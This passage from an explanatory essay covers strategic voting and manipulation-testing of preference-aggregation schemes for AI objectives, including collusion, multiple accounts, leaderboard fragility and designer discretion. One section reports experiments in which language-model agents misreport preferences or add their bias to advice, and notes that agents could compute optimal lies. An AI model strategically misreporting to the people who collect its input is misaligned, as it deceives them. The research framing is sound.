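These conditions are demanding. If a voter cares strongly about 80 decisions and the limit is 50, they have to misreport 30 of them. A voter who knows the other voter agrees with them on a decision can also save a strong report for another decision where it is more useful. A designer can't use this method to choose a single lasting objective, but could apply it to a large collection of separate queries. For example, a survey could let each person mark only a tenth of their comparisons as very important.

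### Making the report itself matter

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) proposes learning from choices that already affect the people making them, as another substitute for money. In the paper's model, people first do some work for their own benefit. A robot infers their preferences from that work and then acts for the whole group. Someone who misrepresents their preferences has to do work that benefits them less.

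They illustrate the effect with three voters and three options under plurality, with ties broken at random and each voter's utilities adding up to 1. Suppose the other two voters support B and C, and the third values A at 0.55, B at 0.40 and C at 0.05. An honest vote for A creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 to the third voter, while a vote for B elects B, which is worth 0.40. If voters also receive the option they vote for as a private benefit, voting for A is worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88, more than the 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 from voting for B.

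With this private benefit, a voter can gain by lying at 1/9 of possible utilities, down from 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues also prove that people never gain by lying if they care enough about the direct consequences of their choices relative to what the robot does. A company could apply this by learning from people's choices between two drafts of something they actually need. This works less well for rules about other people's use of a system, because raters don't experience the consequences themselves.

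### Objections to payments

**Unequal wealth.** A rich voter may pay $500 for a minor convenience, while a poor voter can't pay more than $20 to keep an essential service. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to voters for whom the value of money varies. If honest voters never lose by taking part and the designer never pays them, a truthful rule must maximise a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay, plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. The designer could give poorer voters larger weights, but would need reliable information about wealth, since voters would otherwise have a reason to claim to be poor. Giving every voter equal credits avoids this problem, but a voter loses nothing by spending credits that have no other use.

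**Collusion.** VCG payments don't protect against voters who coordinate. Suppose one voter values A at $10, and two others value B at $1 each. If everyone is honest, A wins. If the two supporters of B both claim to value it at $20, B wins and neither pays anything, because B would still have won if either one had not voted. One person with two accounts can do the same. Checking identities helps with duplicate accounts, and a cap on reported values limits the damage, but neither prevents private agreements. The problem is easier to manage when a few known organisations share a model and can sign contracts.

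**Budgets.** VCG payments may raise far too little to cover costs. If ten people each value a $100 project at $15, it should go ahead, but it would also go ahead without any one of them, so nobody pays. Nisan shows that the payments generally fall short of such a project's cost. A designer who instead pays each voter the total benefit to the others may spend far too much. With 1,000 voters who each value the winning option at $1, the payments would total $999,000 for a benefit worth $1,000.

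The designer can't simply return any money it collects to the voters, because that can reward misreporting. In the two-voter example, if voter 1 receives whatever voter 2 pays, voter 1 can report (1, −0.4), which keeps a as the winner but raises voter 2's payment from 0.25 to 0.45. The designer could instead give the money to someone without a vote, or base each voter's rebate only on other voters' reports. In large electorates the sums are often small. If 1,000 voters each prefer one of two options by $1, nobody pays unless the vote is tied.

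Many countries ban buying votes in public elections, and the United States bans poll taxes in federal ones. Companies that charge their departments for influence over a shared model, or pay raters for their work, are in a very different position. But a public body would need legal advice before charging citizens for influence over an AI system's objective, and many people would object even if the law allowed it. Giving everyone equal credits is easier to defend, but it provides weaker guarantees of honesty.

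## Testing a scheme before relying on it

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions that a working scheme often breaks. Before real voters use the scheme, a designer can find out how much this matters by simulating all of it and trying to cheat.

### How to run the test

1. List the options the system could end up with, and keep the list fixed. If it is uncertain, run the test on several lists.
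2. Draw thousands of profiles that resemble the real voters, and give each simulated voter a utility from 0 to 1 for every option.
3. Work out what the system would do if everyone were honest. Follow the chain to the end, including training, tie-breaks and any review.
4. For each kind of voter, replace the honest report with every possible false one, work out what the system would do, and keep the report that gives the voter the highest true utility.
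5. Record how much the best lie gains, how often any lie gains, and how much welfare changes.
6. Repeat the search for groups, for people with several accounts, and for voters who know only what they could realistically learn. Then let everyone lie at once.

Finding the best lie is easy when there are few options. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries every ballot one voter could cast under five common rules. With five options, it tries 120 rankings, or 32 sets of options under approval voting.

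The designer cannot try every possible list of weights or set of comparisons. They can start with lies that have worked against similar schemes, such as exaggerating a weight or claiming to dislike a feature that rivals want, and use an optimiser to improve on them. The largest gain it finds is a lower bound on what a voter could gain by lying, because a better lie may exist.

A pilot survey with nothing at stake is probably the best source of profiles, since respondents have no reason to lie. Testing more profiles gives a tighter bound on how often lies could succeed. If an exhaustive search finds no successful lie in 30,000 random profiles, the designer can be 95% confident that lies succeed at fewer than one profile in 10,000. This bound applies to the real vote only if the real profile comes from the same distribution.

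### Results that should stop a launch

Almost every useful rule lets a voter who sees all the other ballots gain a lot at some profile, so finding one such case isn't a reason to stop. The designer should set more informative limits before seeing any results, and hold the scheme back if the test shows any of the following:

- A voter with realistic information can expect to gain more by lying than the lie costs them.
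- When everyone lies as well as they can, welfare is lower than a strategyproof alternative would achieve.
- Someone could plausibly assemble a group, or open enough accounts, to choose the result.
- Some set of reports, however unlikely, makes the system do something the designer would never allow.

The comparison with a strategyproof alternative gives the designer a benchmark. In the language-model data that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, random dictatorship kept about 74% of the greatest possible improvement over coin tossing. A scheme for similar voters that keeps 90% when they are honest but 60% when they lie isn't worth using unless the designer has good reason to expect honesty.

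### How often groups can manipulate

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, ran a large test of this kind. They built 126,637 three-candidate elections from surveys in which Germans rated politicians, and treated the ratings as utilities. For each election, they checked whether the voters who preferred some other candidate to the winner under honest voting could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together.

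| Rule | Elections that a group can manipulate | Elections in which honest votes elect the candidate with the highest welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up ratings | 82% | 100% |
| Borda count | 38% | 95.4% |
| Approval voting | 28% | 95.4% |
| Plurality | 23% | 90.3% |
| Maximin | 15% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff | 2% | 94.5% |
| Head-to-head winner if there is one, otherwise instant runoff | 2% | 95.2% |

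Adding up ratings gets a perfect score in the last column by construction. Most of the other rules differ by only about a percentage point in honest welfare but differ greatly in how often a group can manipulate them, so a designer loses little welfare by choosing one that groups can rarely manipulate. Random dictatorship elects the best candidate only 52% of the time.

The source of the profiles can change these results. Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the test with five other sources. An American survey and two of the mathematical models gave similar results. But in a model where every ranking was equally likely, groups could manipulate many of the rules in almost every election. Real electorates usually have a clearer favourite than that model produces.

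Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, explains much of the pattern with a single threshold. In Durand's model, each voter holds one shared ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise. In a large electorate, a group can almost always manipulate a rule when θ is below the threshold, and almost never when θ is above it.

Under plurality with five options, the threshold lies between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.25. At θ = 0.2, the leader gets 20% of first places from the shared ranking and a fifth of the remaining 80%, or 36% in total. Half of the voters with random rankings, 40% of the electorate, prefer a given rival to the leader, and they can elect that rival by all voting for it. At θ = 0.25, the leader has 40% and the group only 37.5%, so the group can't elect the rival.

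| Rule | Threshold with 3 options | With 5 options | With 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality, then a runoff between the top two | 0 | 9% | 15% |
| Maximin | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

Instant runoff does well because, whichever options remain, the leader has an above-average share of first-place votes. Those votes come from people who prefer the leader to the group's candidate. The group can't take them away, so the leader never comes last while that candidate is still in the race.

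Durand compared the predictions with 11,215 profiles based on Netflix film ratings and 10,044 based on political elections. Groups could manipulate far more of the Netflix profiles, but the rules ranked in almost the same order of manipulability in both sets, and that order mostly matched the model. Under instant runoff, groups could manipulate less than 12% of the Netflix profiles for every number of options from 3 to 11. A two-candidate runoff was safer than maximin only with few options, so a designer should run the test with the number of options the scheme will have. Durand's open-source package, SVVAMP, can run this test for many rules.

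These tests rank schemes in almost the reverse order of manipulation leverage, because under the Borda count a useful lie is often available but worth few honest votes, while under instant runoff it is rarely available but can be worth many. Berker and colleagues quote Borda's remark that his scheme was "only intended for honest men", and argue that it can tolerate some dishonest voters if they could get a few honest friends to vote instead of lying.

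### How large the group has to be

A yes-or-no test also treats a conspiracy of half the electorate as no less serious than one of a hundredth. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, distinguishes two kinds of lie, which often need groups of very different sizes. Compromising means moving an option up the ballot so that it wins, and burying means moving an option down so that it loses. Take an electorate like one of Green-Armytage's examples:

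| Share of voters | 49% | 24% | 24% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ABC | BAC | BCA | CBA |

Plurality elects A if everyone is honest, but C's supporters can elect B by voting for B instead. The other rules below elect B if everyone is honest, but A's supporters may be able to elect A by falsely ranking B last.

| Rule | Honest winner | Successful lie | Share of the electorate that must lie |
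|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | C's supporters vote for B | Just over 1% |
| Borda count | B | A's supporters bury B | Just over 26% |
| Maximin | B | A's supporters bury B | Just over 48% |
| Instant runoff | B | None | – |

Under maximin, nearly all of A's supporters would have to lie, which would be hard to arrange in secret. Under plurality, about a third of C's supporters can change the result, and each can see from an ordinary poll what to do. A designer should therefore record the smallest group that succeeds and compare it with existing groups, such as the staff of one company or the users of one AI adviser. For rules that limit each voter's influence to ε, the bound of cε for each member of a group of c gives a quick first check.

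### Manipulators with limited information

An exhaustive search shows what a perfectly informed voter could do. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested less informed voters by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received as input its own utilities and one kind of fact about the whole electorate, such as each candidate's number of first places or the winner of every head-to-head contest. Its score was its average gain over an honest ballot, measured on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and was negative if lying did more harm than good.

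Networks given only the head-to-head winners learned to profit under all eight rules in two of the three models of voters' preferences. They gained most against the Borda count and related rules, and small networks were enough. They gained little against instant runoff, although a perfectly informed voter could gain quite a lot there. Maximin and Split Cycle, a newer rule that also relies on head-to-head contests, resisted best across all three models. In the third model, where voters and candidates are points on a plane, even the best networks couldn't profit against either rule.

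The results also suggest what a designer can safely publish while voting is open. With six candidates, first-place totals helped the networks manipulate plurality but hardly helped under the other rules, while head-to-head results helped across a much wider range of rules. Networks that knew only who would win an honest vote achieved 30% to 40% of a perfect manipulator's gain under instant runoff and almost none of it under maximin.

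These networks learned each rule from many sample elections and never faced other strategic voters. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically, and how much a successful lie harms the other voters.

### What people do

Human voters often manipulate less than the theory allows. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in laboratory elections under the Borda count, even among participants who knew they were better informed than others about everyone's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when participants could also see how the others had voted. Kube and Puppe conclude that uncertainty was important, while a dislike of unequal results made practically no difference. Their results support keeping running totals secret.

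*Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in the laboratory. Participants voted honestly most often under plurality, and also chose the best response to the other voters most often. They did both least often under the Borda count, which suggests that many of their insincere ballots were mistakes. A designer should therefore measure the welfare lost to all insincere votes, including those that fail to help the voter. Strategyproof rules need this check too, since *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) points out that people often misreport their preferences even under them.

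Voters who cast honest ballots may still be strategic. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated that 63% to 85% of voters in Japanese general elections were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite. The rest presumably had nothing to gain by switching. If a designer changes the rule or the options so that switching benefits voters, the share of false ballots could rise quickly, and a pilot in which nearly everyone voted honestly would not have revealed that risk.

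### Language models as voters

People increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents, so a designer may also want to know how these agents vote. There is still little direct evidence. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark of 600 five-voter elections, half of which one voter can manipulate, but have so far reported results only for simple baselines. A random ballot improves the result for that voter in 22% of the manipulable elections overall, ranging from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant runoff. A model has to beat these rates to show skill.

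The benchmark distinguishes lies that succeed, lies that fail, and lies told when none could succeed. It also varies the instructions, for example by asking the model for the best possible result or reminding it that honest voting matters. This variation is necessary because a prompt can cause the behaviour being tested. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), which simulates elections with language models, the prompt for plurality votes mentions wasted votes and permits strategic voting, so the results can't show how often models would vote strategically unprompted.

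Tests outside voting show large differences between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small models on the same strategyproof bidding procedure. One bid exactly its true value in all 30 runs, while the other did so in only one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents full information about everyone's preferences. Agents that misreported got better partners under one manipulable procedure but often did worse under a more complicated one.

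A designer shouldn't rely on such failures for protection, because an agent that can write and run code can run the exhaustive search itself instead of reasoning its way to the best lie.

### One person with many accounts

Under a strategyproof rule, a voter can't gain by lying on a single ballot but may still gain by casting several truthful ones. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. In the earlier example of five voters with ideal weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the voter at 0.6 can raise the median from 0.3 to 0.6 by reporting 0.6 from two extra accounts. Under random dictatorship, a voter with two accounts has almost twice the usual chance of deciding the result.

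False-name-proof rules exist, but their outcomes can't depend on how many votes a side gets once it has at least one. Suppose a rule chooses between A and B, and accounts are free. If one more ballot for A raised A's chance, a supporter of A would cast it from a second account. If it lowered A's chance, the last supporter to vote would have done better to stay away. A's chance must therefore be the same with one ballot for A as with a thousand. The outcome can depend only on whether each side has any supporters, so a rule that treats A and B alike must decide by coin toss whenever the vote isn't unanimous.

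The practical remedy is to make extra accounts expensive by checking identities or recruiting voters from a known list. Testers should then find how many accounts someone needs to change the result, and compare the cost of those accounts with what that person could gain.

Public leaderboards for AI models show how small the number can be. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF also uses. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, measured how many votes they had to remove from several collections to change the top model:

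| Collection | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, rated by experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues chose the votes with hindsight, so two ordinary visitors could not have planned this. The two leading models on Chatbot Arena were also versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so their order mattered little. But Min and colleagues, cited in the same paper, show that adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million can significantly change the top of the ranking. The expert ratings were much harder to overturn, perhaps because MT-bench uses carefully designed questions as well as expert judges.

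Outsiders can't easily check afterwards whether anyone voted more than once. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the public Arena data don't identify voters, and one person may have cast several of the votes. A designer who publishes ballots could give each voter a random label, so that others could look for people who voted unusually often without learning who they are.

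### Votes that shape later votes

A series of strategyproof votes may not be strategyproof as a whole. In the earlier profile of 23 voters, the head-to-head majorities form a cycle. Suppose the designer holds a vote between A and B, then a vote between the winner and C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B by 12 to 11 and then loses to C. But if a single voter with the ranking ABC votes for B in the first round, B wins and then beats C by 13 to 10. That voter gets their second choice instead of their last by voting against their favorite, even though no voter can gain by voting dishonestly in a two-way vote held on its own.

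The same problem can arise whenever earlier answers determine later questions. Some preference surveys choose each comparison to resolve what is still uncertain about a rater. A rater who understands this may answer falsely early on to get questions on which their answers will count for more. The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the questions in advance, but will then need more of them. Otherwise, the test has to search over complete plans for answering instead of single answers.

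Voters who react to published results create another difficulty, because the outcome can depend on when the designer stops. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies repeated plurality votes in which everyone responds to the last count at the same time. In one of its examples, four voters prefer A, then B. Three prefer B but like A almost as much, and two prefer C but like B almost as much. Their votes change as follows:

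| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and later | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In the second round, C's supporters move to B to stop A, while B's supporters move to A for fear of C. Once C is no longer a threat, B's supporters return to B, and B wins. A designer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that A had overwhelming support. In other cases the votes never settle, so a test that lets all voters lie at once should report the range of outcomes it passes through, not only the last one.

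### Whether the designer keeps to the rule

Voters have reason to be honest under a strategyproof rule only if they believe the designer will follow it. If the designer reads the reports and then does whatever seems best, the reports are cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in 1982.

Suppose a designer wants to set the strictness of a rule at the level that is best for the public, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only one company knows this level, and it would like the rule to be 0.1 stricter. The designer can't rely on exact reports from the company, because if the designer believed them, the company would add 0.1 to the true level, and if the designer subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the company would add 0.2.

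The company can credibly convey only whether the best level is below or above 0.3. The designer then chooses 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the reported range. If the best level is exactly 0.3, the company wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of 0.3. If the company wanted the rule to be at least 0.25 stricter than the public's best level, it could not credibly convey anything.

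Now suppose the designer can make a binding promise to adopt whatever level the company asks for, up to 0.9. The company then does best to ask for what it wants, and the designer's average squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.009. The company also gets closer to its ideal on average. This is Moulin's median rule for one voter, with phantoms at 0 and 0.9. But once the company has asked for, say, 0.5, the designer knows that 0.4 would be better for the public and is tempted to break the promise. If companies expect the designer to break it, the benefit disappears.

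*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight language models in the company's position. Without further guidance, they reported the true value plus their bias, so a designer who knows the bias can subtract it. Some reasoning models could work out Crawford and Sobel's vaguer messages when told how many to use. But sending those messages usually made the models' results worse, because the simulated designer had already adapted to the sender. The experiment therefore doesn't show how such models would behave when vague messages would benefit them.

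### What else the designer controls

A designer who follows the announced rule can still steer the result by choosing the rule's inputs. In the 23-voter example, the option that enters last wins, so the designer can pick the winner by setting the order of the two votes.

Adding an option can be just as effective. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins under the Borda count by 3 points to 2. If the designer adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and B′ gets 2. B now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. In simulations, Green-Armytage found the Borda count the most vulnerable of eight rules to such additions. Plurality was the most vulnerable to withdrawals, since similar options split their supporters' votes. Huang and colleagues cite a related problem in AI leaderboards that use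 a version of the Borda count, where adding many slightly weaker near-copies of a model can raise its rank.

Features and weights give the designer similar power. If each reported weight has a maximum of 1, splitting thoroughness into three closely related features lets a voter put three times as much weight on it. The designer also chooses how to treat ties. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, but that its developers also suggested leaving ties out.

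A designer can examine this power in the same way as the voters' power, by running the count on the same reports with every reasonable list of options, set of features and weighting of voters. If the winner changes often, the votes determine the result less than they appear to. Publishing these choices and the counting program before the vote, and having an independent body run the count, would make them harder to change afterwards.

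### When manipulation does no harm

Some lies improve the result of a vote, although people commonly regard manipulation as a major flaw of democratic voting, as Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) note in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*. In the electorate where 49% of voters have the ranking ABC, suppose everyone values their second choice at 0.6. When C's supporters vote for B under plurality, B replaces A as the winner and average welfare rises from 0.63 to 0.79. In the nine-voter example, strategic voting also elects the option that beats both others head to head. A designer who prevented all such lies could make most voters worse off.

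Lies can also lower welfare. If A's supporters bury B under the Borda count in the same electorate, average welfare falls from 0.79 to 0.63. Green-Armytage and colleagues judge that compromising may raise or lower welfare in a single election, while successful burying is likely to lower it. This is a reason for a test to record which kinds of lies work under a rule, as well as how often lying works.

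Relying on helpful lies also has drawbacks. They depend on voters having good information and using it well, which probably favours people with more time, money or expert advice. A better rule can often get the same benefit without them, since the Borda count, maximin and instant runoff all elect B from honest ballots. Habitual compromising also hides support for new options. If all of C's supporters vote for B, the count shows no support for C, and a designer later deciding whether to develop C further will find no reason in the votes to do so.
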